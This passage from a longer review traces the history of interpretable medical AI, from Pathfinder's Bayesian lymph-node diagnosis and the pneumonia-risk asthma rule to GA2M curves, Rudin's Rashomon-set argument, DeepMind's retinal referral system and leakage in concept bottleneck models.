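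This reasoning produced a record of causes and effects that software could turn into an English explanation. Schwartz and colleagues considered this essential because any consultant has to justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient. However, a program that explored every case in full causal detail, including the easy ones, was too slow to be practical even on the fast computers of the day. One solution was to start with shallow associations and reason in causal detail only when they failed to resolve the case.

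The article gives no accuracy figures for the causal programs and says that this work had produced insights but no clinically useful programs. At the time, the evidence for imitating physicians was therefore mostly an argument about what difficult cases require, while the evidence for probability programs came from trials on one fairly narrow problem.

### Pathfinder and the next question

Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, applied probability to a larger area of medicine. It helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. It covered about 60 diseases and more than 100 features, such as the share of the tissue occupied by follicles (round clusters of immune cells). General pathologists find this work difficult. In one large study of lymphoma, specialists changed as many as 65% of the general pathologists'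 diagnoses for certain diseases.

The first version of Pathfinder used rules. Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied the knowledge, found it frustrating because it went through the rules in a fixed order and asked questions that had nothing to do with the diseases still under consideration. The team replaced it with a version that followed a loop psychologists had observed in physicians: note some features, list the diseases that fit, choose the next feature to look at, and repeat. Pathfinder imitated experts in following this loop, but it used a calculation to choose which feature to ask about next.

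Early versions chose the most informative feature, meaning the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about the disease. An invented example shows how this can conflict with a pathologist's habits. Suppose four diseases are equally likely, one benign and three malignant, and each feature gives a clear yes or no. The most informative question splits the four into two pairs, and a second question identifies the disease. But one pair mixes the benign disease with a malignant one, and a pathologist may want to know first whether the patient has cancer. If she starts with that question, she finishes after one question a quarter of the time. Otherwise three diseases remain, which take another 5/3 questions on average. Her order therefore takes 2.25 questions on average instead of 2.

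*The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1986) discusses how hard it was to justify advice from a strategy that optimised information, and how the team made the strategy easier to explain. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) gives more detail. Users found Pathfinder confusing because it always worked with the finest distinctions available, while they preferred to think about groups of similar diseases and to move between groups in a particular order. The team collected several such groupings from pathologists and let the user choose among them during a case. The update doesn't report how many extra questions the groupings required, so how much efficiency was lost is unknown.

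A later version of Pathfinder also weighed the consequences of a misdiagnosis. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for a harmless infection can be fatal, while taking antibiotics unnecessarily does a patient little harm. For each feature, Pathfinder calculated how much knowing it would improve the expected result for the patient, subtracted the cost of the observation, and recommended the feature with the highest net value. It justified the recommendation with a bar chart. In one case the two leading candidates were early AIDS and a benign overgrowth of follicles, and the program suggested looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The chart showed that their presence would greatly favour AIDS and their absence would slightly favour the benign condition. No pathologist would do the full calculation in their head, but the chart let them quickly see why the feature was worth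 checking.

### Comparing the inference methods

Pathfinder's designers initially shared the doubts about independence and combined evidence with a version of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability that was popular in their group. Nathwani was satisfied with it. They then switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling him, and after a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

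*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) reports a formal test from the late 1980s. A trainee pathologist recorded the features of 26 difficult cases, of which 24 were usable. Nathwani then rated from 0 to 10 how well each method's probabilities matched his own beliefs, without being told which method had produced them. Bayes' theorem with the independence assumption scored 8.52, a method closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors scored 7.33, and the Dempster–Shafer version scored 0.03. The last score is probably largely due to a flaw in the team's version of the theory, in which a finding that ruled out a disease left its score unchanged.

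The difference between the first two methods mattered less than their ratings suggest. Both led to the best available diagnosis in 17 of the 24 cases, and the expected harm to patients from their errors was identical. The test also compared the methods with the judgement of Nathwani, who had supplied the probabilities, so it measured agreement with one expert rather than whether the diagnoses were true. Even so, Bayes' theorem came closest of the three methods to the expert's opinions, which is some evidence against the view that researchers should avoid probability because people don't think that way.

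Heckerman and colleagues explain that the rival methods (certainty factors, QMR's scores and the Dempster–Shafer version) all amount mathematically to a form of Bayesian updating, with stronger independence assumptions than the simple Bayesian method makes. They give the example of a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, makes appendicitis more likely. If a woman also has vaginal bleeding, which points to a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, peritonitis becomes more likely, and the rule then raises the probability of appendicitis. That probability should fall, because the pregnancy already accounts for the peritonitis.

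To address this, the team built a belief network, a diagram in which arrows connect the features that influence one another, so that the program no longer counted related findings as separate evidence. In a test on 53 cases, Heckerman and colleagues found that the expert gave the network a score of 8.94 and the independent version 7.99. They also estimated the harm from wrong diagnoses in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average fell from 340 per case with the independent version to 16 with the network, though the figures varied so widely between cases that a few bad errors could account for much of the difference. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Daphne Koller report that the network agreed with the experts in 50 of the 53 cases and the independent version in 47. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* found that the network was at least as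 accurate as the expert who had helped build it.

### Imitation for accuracy and imitation for explanation

The Leeds result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a program must imitate experts to be accurate. The program's table consisted of symptoms and signs that surgeons recorded every day, so it used their concepts, but it did not follow their reasoning steps. It beat registrars by almost 15 percentage points using the registrars' own findings. Heckerman and colleagues go further and argue that imitation can reduce accuracy, because a program that copies experts tends to copy their mistakes. For example, physicians often forget to consider how common a disease is, but a calculation using Bayes' theorem requires that number.

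These results don't answer the worry about breadth, because the Leeds program and Pathfinder both assumed that the patient had exactly one of the listed diseases. That assumption is reasonable for lymph nodes, where two diseases almost always appear in different nodes or in different parts of the same one. It poorly describes an elderly patient whose heart failure, kidney disease and drugs all affect one another, the kind of patient the causal programs were for. These trials can't show whether the causal programs would have been more accurate on such patients than a good belief network.

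The case for imitating physicians is stronger for explanation, though this too depends on what the physician wants explained. A Bayesian program can report faithfully that one finding multiplied the odds of appendicitis by six and another by two. A surgeon can check both findings at the bedside and ask for the answer without one of them. But the program needs causal knowledge to explain why a finding goes with the disease. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children had a similar gap, because it didn't mention that the drug can stain developing teeth.

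Pathfinder's groupings suggest that designers can sometimes make a program imitate physicians only where the user needs it and leave the rest unchanged. The order of the questions doesn't affect the probabilities that a given set of answers produces. A pathologist who prefers to decide first whether a disease is benign or malignant may have to look at a few more features, but she gets the same diagnosis if she ends up recording the same ones.

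## Pneumonia risk and the accuracy cost of a readable model

MYCIN's evaluation did not establish how much accuracy a system loses by using readable rules. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University compared readable and opaque models for predicting deaths from pneumonia. Physicians must decide which pneumonia patients need hospital care and which can safely take antibiotics at home. Hospital treatment costs roughly 20 times as much, so the researchers wanted a model that could identify low-risk patients before admission.

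### Eight methods on the same patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The eight included a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights, a program that learned if-then rules, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability.

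The researchers used each model to select the patients with the lowest predicted risk, then counted how many of them had died. Whether they selected 10% of patients or 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When they selected 30%, fewer than 1.5% of the selected patients had died. The neural network and logistic regression both did well, and the researchers estimated that they would need at least 27,000 cases, and often hundreds of thousands, to establish a difference between logistic regression and any of the other models. One of the models used only nine findings and ten numbers.

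In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain that the rule learner searched the records for rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program then chose a subset of the rules, based on how much worse it was to call a dying patient low-risk than to call a survivor high-risk. When the two errors counted equally, the chosen rules were right for 90% of patients, but only because they called almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When calling a dying patient low-risk counted 30 times as much, the rules called 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. Overall accuracy fell to 45%, but a physician deciding whom to send home would much prefer these rules.

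A physician could read any one of these rules, but the whole model was harder to read because the rule sets in the 1997 study contained 90 to 427 rules, and a vote settled conflicts between their predictions.

### The asthma rule

One rule stated that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 don't mention this rule. The account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the project. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using this pattern to decide who could go home would have meant sending away patients who survived only because they were treated in hospital.

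In 1997, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails here. They had to assume this because their database contained only hospital patients. Collecting better data would have required assigning some very sick people to stay at home, which would have been unethical.

The team reasoned that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. They judged the network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could fix it by changing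 one weight.

The researchers could have partly inspected the network by running each record through it twice, once with asthma marked as present and once as absent, to see how the predicted risk changed. With only 46 findings, they could have tested each one this way. This would probably have exposed the asthma problem, though dangerous combinations of findings would have been harder to find.

It is less clear how much accuracy they gave up. Caruana and colleagues report that the neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on the 14,199 patients, and by 0.86 to 0.77 on another data set. The 0.86 and 0.77 appear to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients and counted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. The best network scored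 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many cases, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing its inputs caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.851, and a simple Bayesian model of the kind used in Leeds scored 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the network, so most of the gap comes from one poor logistic regression result.

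### A model made of curves

Logistic regression is easy to read but rigid. If age has a positive weight, each extra year must add the same amount to the risk score, whether the patient is 25 or 75. The model that Caruana and colleagues proposed in 2015 replaces each weight with a curve. It is called a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

g(E[*y*]) = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

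The outcome *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[*y*] is the probability of death. The function *g* converts that probability into log odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The constant *b* is the starting score, which corresponds to the average risk. Each *f*ᵢ is a curve for one finding, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of findings, which a physician can view as a heat map. Without the grids, the model is an ordinary generalized additive model, or GAM.

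The training program first fits the single curves, using many small decision trees. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of findings by how much each would reduce the error the curves leave. For pneumonia it kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The grid for age and cancer showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

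A physician could get a prediction by reading one number off each graph and adding them all to a starting score. For pneumonia, the starting score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old, which brings the score to −1.85 and the risk to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1.0. If everything else about the patient is average, the score is then at least −0.85 and the risk about 30% or more.

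### Reading a curve and removing a term

The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, rises slowly until 66, and then climbs steeply until it levels off in the late eighties. A physician would expect roughly that shape, but might not expect the small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance, could explain the first jump. They suggest that the second could arise because physicians treat patients over 85 differently, or that it may be an error in the model, since the data are sparser at that age.

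Asthma has only two values, so its graph is a single step down, which means the model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. A physician who knows how hospitals treat asthmatic patients can see that this is wrong as a guide to admission. She can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average prediction.

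The graphs also showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

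### The measured cost

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the same 14,199 pneumonia patients, then on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For the second task, they trained on about 196,000 patients and tested on about 101,000, with 3,956 findings for each patient. The two opaque methods were random forests and LogitBoost, which builds a prediction in steps, each correcting the errors of the one before.

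| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M (curves and pairs) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM (single curves) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The readable GA2M beat both opaque methods at predicting pneumonia risk. It trailed LogitBoost by 0.0002 at predicting return to hospital, a difference of two in every 10,000 pairs of patients. The table doesn't include the neural network from the 1990s. If that network was about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression on the pneumonia patients, it would have scored about 0.86, roughly level with GA2M.

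Using the experts' categories reduced accuracy more than making the model readable did. For the logistic regression, physicians had divided each measurement into ranges that made clinical sense to them, such as ages 40 to 54 and 55 to 63. When the researchers trained GA2M on those ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

Whether a difference of 0.01 matters depends on the use. In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues argued that even small improvements in prediction could bring large benefits for a disease as common and expensive as pneumonia, which would justify looking for the most accurate model available. The 2015 comparison also leaves out newer models, including foundation models for tables, which are neural networks trained in advance on many data sets, so it can't show how much less accurate an additive model is than those.

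The model for the second task is also hard to call readable, because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms for each patient and showing the most important ones first. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and the top terms were mostly counts of earlier hospital stays. The six largest terms added about 1.5 points to the score, but moving from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes about 5. A physician who saw only those six terms would see less than a third of the increase. A dangerous term like the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed among thousands.

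### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In the 2018 paper against explaining opaque models, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with naturally meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin says simple and complex methods usually perform about equally on such data once the columns are well prepared.

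One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it may not be the strongest opaque model for the task. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead. Rudin reports that the readable and opaque entries performed equally well.

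Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in the data. Rudin's group worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that went back to the 19th century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Showing readable models to the power company's engineers led to corrections that helped far more, a benefit that benchmarks with fixed data sets don't measure.

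Readable models do cost more effort to build. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set is computationally hard, and older programs took shortcuts that could produce 200 conditions where five would have done. This is one reason why Rudin objects to comparisons that use a decision-tree algorithm from 1984.

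### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Rudin uses the effect to explain why accurate readable models should exist. If there are many good models, she argues, at least one is probably readable.

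Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. For a class of models *F*, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error *L* is within a margin θ of the best:

*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + θ }

If the best model is wrong for 10% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong for at most 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that falls in this set.

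The size of the ratio matters a great deal. If the readable models were a random sample of *k* models from a much larger class, and a share *r* of that class was accurate, the chance that the sample contained no accurate model would be about (1 − *r*)^*k*. With 500 readable models, that chance is 0.7% if the ratio is 1%, and 95% if the ratio is one in 10,000. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind but acknowledge that the random sample is artificial. Readable models are a special group and could all lie in a part of the class where no model fits well.

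Another of their theorems assumes that an accurate simple model exists. Under that assumption, with high probability, the best simple model's training error exceeds the best complex model's true error by no more than the margin plus a term for sampling luck. With 9,847 patients and 95% confidence, that term is about 1.2 percentage points. Nobody can check the assumption, because it concerns errors on the whole population, not only on the patients in the data. Without assuming that such a model exists, Semenova and colleagues show that a large Rashomon set guarantees one if small changes to a model change its errors only slightly and every complex model has a simple one close to it. Whether readable models lie that close to the complex ones depends on the problem.

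The rest of the support is observational. Semenova and colleagues tried increasingly complex decision trees and polynomials on 52 public data sets, and in every case the error fell at first and then levelled off. They also suggest that similar scores from very different methods are a practical sign of a large Rashomon set. The eight pneumonia models fit that description.

### Noisy records, images and text

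Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a reason to expect large Rashomon sets in medical records. Medical outcomes are noisy, meaning that two patients with identical records can fare differently. A complex model tends to fit the noise in its training data and then do badly on new patients, so analysts are pushed towards simpler models. Among simpler models, a larger share are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves that last step for decision trees, under certain assumptions about the data, and reports calculations on 19 data sets that agree with it.

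Photographs are different because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving without running into noise. Rudin says this is true of most work on images and language, and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there. Rudin also says that these networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". This goes further than the theorems, which give conditions under which a simple model will do as well but don't establish that every noisy data set meets those conditions.

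Image problems can be noisy too, so the distinction between noisy and noise-free problems doesn't quite match the one between tables and images. Whether an X-ray shows a broken bone is nearly a fixed fact, but whether the patient will die within a year is uncertain even with a perfect image. Even if many models predicted death about equally well, the simple ones would still be unreadable, because a short formula over individual pixels means nothing to a radiologist. A readable image model needs parts or concepts that people recognise. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the throat of a particular species of sparrow, and reports that they were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. In medical imaging, how much accuracy a readable model loses depends on which concepts its designers choose.

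### How a readable curve can mislead

A GA2M graph accurately shows the model's calculation, but that calculation is based on associations. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal effects, and say that some curves would change if they retrained the model with a finding added or removed.

This can defeat the repair that makes the model attractive, which is that a physician can delete a misleading term. Suppose that nearly all the asthmatic patients wheeze and few others do, and that the special treatment lowers the asthmatic patients' score by 0.4. The model could assign the whole 0.4 to asthma, split it equally between asthma and wheezing, or assign it all to wheezing, and its predictions would be almost the same. Deleting the asthma term would remove all, half or none of the false reassurance, respectively. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could make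 things worse, because the model would probably shift the whole effect onto wheezing, where the physician might not think to look.

The Rashomon effect is therefore both an argument for readable models and a problem for them. Breiman used it to warn that two statisticians could fit the same data equally well and draw different conclusions about how nature works. Rudin agrees that a single model is a poor guide to causes and recommends studying causes with separate methods.

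Even when the physician finds the right term, she can't work out its correct value from the data. Setting the asthma term to zero would remove its effect on the prediction, although Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they don't go to hospital. The database has no asthmatic patients who stayed at home, so she would have to choose the new value from her own knowledge. Her correction would probably also lower the model's AUC, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive treatment.

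## Eye scans and models built on concepts that clinicians use

The pneumonia records consisted of findings that physicians have words for, but a scan of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, consists of about 29 million brightness values. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that processes these scans with two neural networks. The team, mostly from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, trained the first to turn the scan into a readable, labelled map of the tissue and the second to turn the map into referral advice.

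### The retinal scan system

The scans came from optical coherence tomography, which works rather like ultrasound but with near-infrared light. Each scan is a stack of 128 slices through the retina. The mapping network gives every point in the stack one of 15 labels, which cover healthy layers, signs of disease such as fluid, and flaws in the image. Ophthalmologists made its training data by labelling about three slices from each of 877 scans by hand.

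The referral network works from the finished map, not the scan, and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It learned from the maps of 14,884 scans for which clinicians had established the right answer.

The team tested the system on 997 new patients, using their later medical records to decide what the referral should have been. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Eight Moorfields clinicians judged the same scans. The best two, both retina specialists, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, which is too close to 5.5% to establish a difference. The other six did significantly worse. When the clinicians could also see the patient's notes and a photograph of the retina, which the system never had, five of the eight did about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

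De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go directly from the scan to the referral, and it too was wrong for 5.5% of patients. Using the map therefore didn't measurably reduce accuracy. However, with 997 patients, only an error rate below 3.9% or above 7.3% would have differed significantly from 5.5%. The direct network also used settings chosen for the referral network, which may have made it less accurate, and it wasn't trained on the hand-coloured slices.

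### A new scanner

The system was at first wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned on another manufacturer's machine, because tissue looked different on these scans and the mapping network labelled the differences as extra layers of retina. Ophthalmologists coloured in slices from 152 scans made on the new machine, and the team retrained the mapping network on the old and new slices together, without changing the referral network. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four patients. Five retina specialists who also had the patients' notes were wrong for between 1.7% and 3.4% of patients.

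Fluid under the retina may look sharper on one machine than on another, but once the map labels it as fluid, it means the same for the patient. The referral network could therefore keep everything it had learned from nearly 15,000 scans about what such maps mean. A network trained directly on scans doesn't learn how tissue looks separately from what it means, so retraining it would probably have required many new scans with confirmed diagnoses.

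The maps also made the failure visible. The team had trained five copies of the mapping network, which produced very different maps from the new scans. An ophthalmologist could have seen this disagreement on the screen, but could not have told from the word "routine" alone whether the network was working.

But the referral network is opaque, so an ophthalmologist who agrees with the map still can't follow how the system got from the map to "urgent". The map also gives each point only one label, so the referral network can't use anything the 15 labels leave out. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out the design for other conditions.

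### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a more general version of this design. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of findings that experts have named in advance, and its diagnosis can depend on nothing else:

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

Here *x* is the image, *g* is a network that turns the image into a list of concept scores, called the bottleneck, and *f* is a model that turns those scores into the diagnosis *y*.

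Suppose a model diagnoses knee arthritis from two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3. It multiplies the score for joint narrowing by 0.4 and the score for bone spurs by 0.5, adds the results, and diagnoses arthritis if the total is at least 1. For one patient, it scores narrowing at 1 and bone spurs at 2. The total is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so it diagnoses arthritis. The radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She sets that score to 0, the total drops to 0.4, and the model no longer diagnoses arthritis. She couldn't make this correction in a network that goes straight from pixels to diagnosis, because it doesn't produce a separate score for bone spurs.

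Koh and colleagues built a model of this kind from 36,369 knee X-rays. It scored ten concepts, including joint narrowing and bone spurs, and used the scores to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Its typical error (the root mean square) was between 0.418 and 0.435 of a grade, depending on how they trained it, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network without the bottleneck. The bottleneck model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

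The task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these concepts when they assign the grade. On a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of photographs and the bottleneck models misclassified 19.9% to 24.3%.

Koh and colleagues tested corrections by replacing the knee model's concept scores with the ones radiologists had recorded. Replacing two of the ten cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in this experiment, and the researchers assumed that the person making the correction would be right. The benefit also depended on how the model was trained. When training gave accurate concepts very little weight compared with accurate grades, replacing the model's concept scores with the radiologists' made its grades slightly worse.

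### Missing concepts and leakage

A bottleneck model will be inaccurate if the list of concepts omits something that predicts the disease. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an artificial example. Each case has three independent yes-or-no properties, each true half the time, and the correct answer is "yes" if at least two are true. The model has concepts for only two of them. If those two agree, they determine the answer, but if they disagree, the answer depends on the missing property and the model can do no better than chance.

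The model has to guess on half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases. If we pick one positive and one negative case at random, both are guesses a quarter of the time, and guessing puts half of those pairs in the wrong order. The best possible AUC is therefore 1 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network on the true values of the two properties, and it scored exactly 0.875.

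The bottleneck model, which had the same two concepts, scored 0.999 because its concept scores were not limited to yes or no. For example, a model could give a score of 0.95 when the first property and the missing one are both true, and 0.75 when only the first is true. A person would read both scores as "probably yes", but the rest of the model can use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. In the experiment, each concept score predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75.

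A radiologist who sees "bone spur: 0.75" would not know that the number also encodes something else about the joint. If she is sure there is a spur and changes the score to 1, she also changes the hidden information, and the diagnosis may change for a reason unrelated to spurs. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), a paper on lung nodules, notes that this leakage both inflates accuracy and makes corrections less reliable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that the more a model leaks, the less its overseers can know about how it reaches its predictions.

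Training the concepts separately from the diagnosis doesn't prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits. The right answer was always no, so the scores should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. But a second network used them to do this with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, because the scores still varied with how the digit looked.

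One remedy, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round every concept to yes or no, which removes the decimals that carry the extra information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about a simple image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) reports that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but it relied on post hoc explanations, which can themselves be unfaithful.

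### Heart volumes of two millilitres

Concepts can also lose their meaning without any leakage. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a model on ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The two concepts were the chamber's volume when full and its volume after contracting:

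ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

Han and Kim at first trained the model only to get the ejection fraction right, so nothing in the training favoured realistic volumes. A heart whose volume falls from 120 to 50 millilitres has an ejection fraction of 58%, but so does one whose volume falls from 2.4 to 1.0. The model's average error in ejection fraction was 6.9 percentage points, about the same as the 7.1 of a network without concepts. But it estimated the full volume of every heart at between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, when the true average was 92.

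A cardiologist would notice a two-millilitre heart at once, but she might not notice if the volumes were wrong by a third. She also uses the full volume to judge whether the heart is enlarged. When Han and Kim also trained the model on the true volumes in millilitres, the average error in the full volume fell from 90 to 26 millilitres, while the error in the ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points. All of these models were fairly weak. A standard video network they included for reference had an error of 4.8 points.

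### Whether leakage is always bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. Labelling concepts is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that will matter, so most lists are incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In a test on bird photographs with only 22 attributes, a model restricted to those attributes identified 47.6% of the birds, while one that could also use 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3% and predicted the attributes almost equally well.

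Corrections still worked in the larger model because of how Espinosa Zarlenga trained it. During training, the program replaced the predicted attributes with the true ones and penalised the model if it then named the wrong species. This encouraged the model to use the attributes where it could and the unlabelled numbers for the rest. Corrections had little effect on similar models trained without the penalty.

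*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects to extra channels like these because part of the prediction no longer depends on anything a person can understand. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts can also give only a partial explanation, and is less accurate. That seems right for birds, but a radiologist has more reason to worry about 500 unlabelled numbers, since they might encode which hospital took the scan, and she can't correct a number without knowing what it represents. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem for neural networks in general.

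### Concepts attached to large image models

Recent projects add concepts to a foundation model trained on a great many images. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) tested one such model on breast cancer with and without a bottleneck. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. Koh and colleagues trained several bottleneck models, as did Han and Kim, and the table shows the most accurate one from each study. For Harmanani and colleagues, it shows the plain bottleneck, without the extra training text they tried later.

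| Task | Measure | Through concepts | Directly from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal referral (De Fauw and colleagues) | wrong referrals | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Knee arthritis (Koh and colleagues) | typical error, in grades | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Ejection fraction (Han and Kim) | average error, in points | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Breast ultrasound (Harmanani and colleagues) | AUC | 0.918 | 0.935 |
| Mammography (Harmanani and colleagues) | AUC | 0.818 | 0.824 |
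| Bird species (Koh and colleagues) | wrong species | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Bird species (Harmanani and colleagues) | wrong species | 33.0% | 14.3% |

In the medical tasks, using named concepts lowers AUC by 0 to about 0.02, and the two breast cancer gaps are not much larger than the variation between training runs. When Harmanani and colleagues also trained the bottleneck on reports that another model had written with the help of clinical guidelines, it scored 0.920 on ultrasound and 0.831 on mammography, where it did slightly better than the direct model. Medicine may have an advantage here because radiologists have spent decades agreeing on which findings matter. The much larger loss in the last row can't be entirely due to the concepts, since Koh and colleagues used the same number of attributes and lost far less. Concepts that software chose did badly in medicine. One method that doesn't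 need labels from experts scored only 0.60 on the breast ultrasound images.

Harmanani and colleagues' most accurate model predicts both the diagnosis and the concepts directly from the image, so it isn't a bottleneck model. It scored 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammography. A language model then writes a post hoc explanation from the diagnosis, the concepts and a clinical guideline. If a radiologist corrected a concept, the explanation might change, but the diagnosis would not.

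Also, accuracy that seems to come from the concepts can come from something else. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, used two foundation models to predict whether lung nodules were malignant. On patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the versions with eight concepts that radiologists use had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73, compared with 0.60 and 0.67 without them. However, the concept versions also received the nodule's size, which alone gave an AUC of 0.73.

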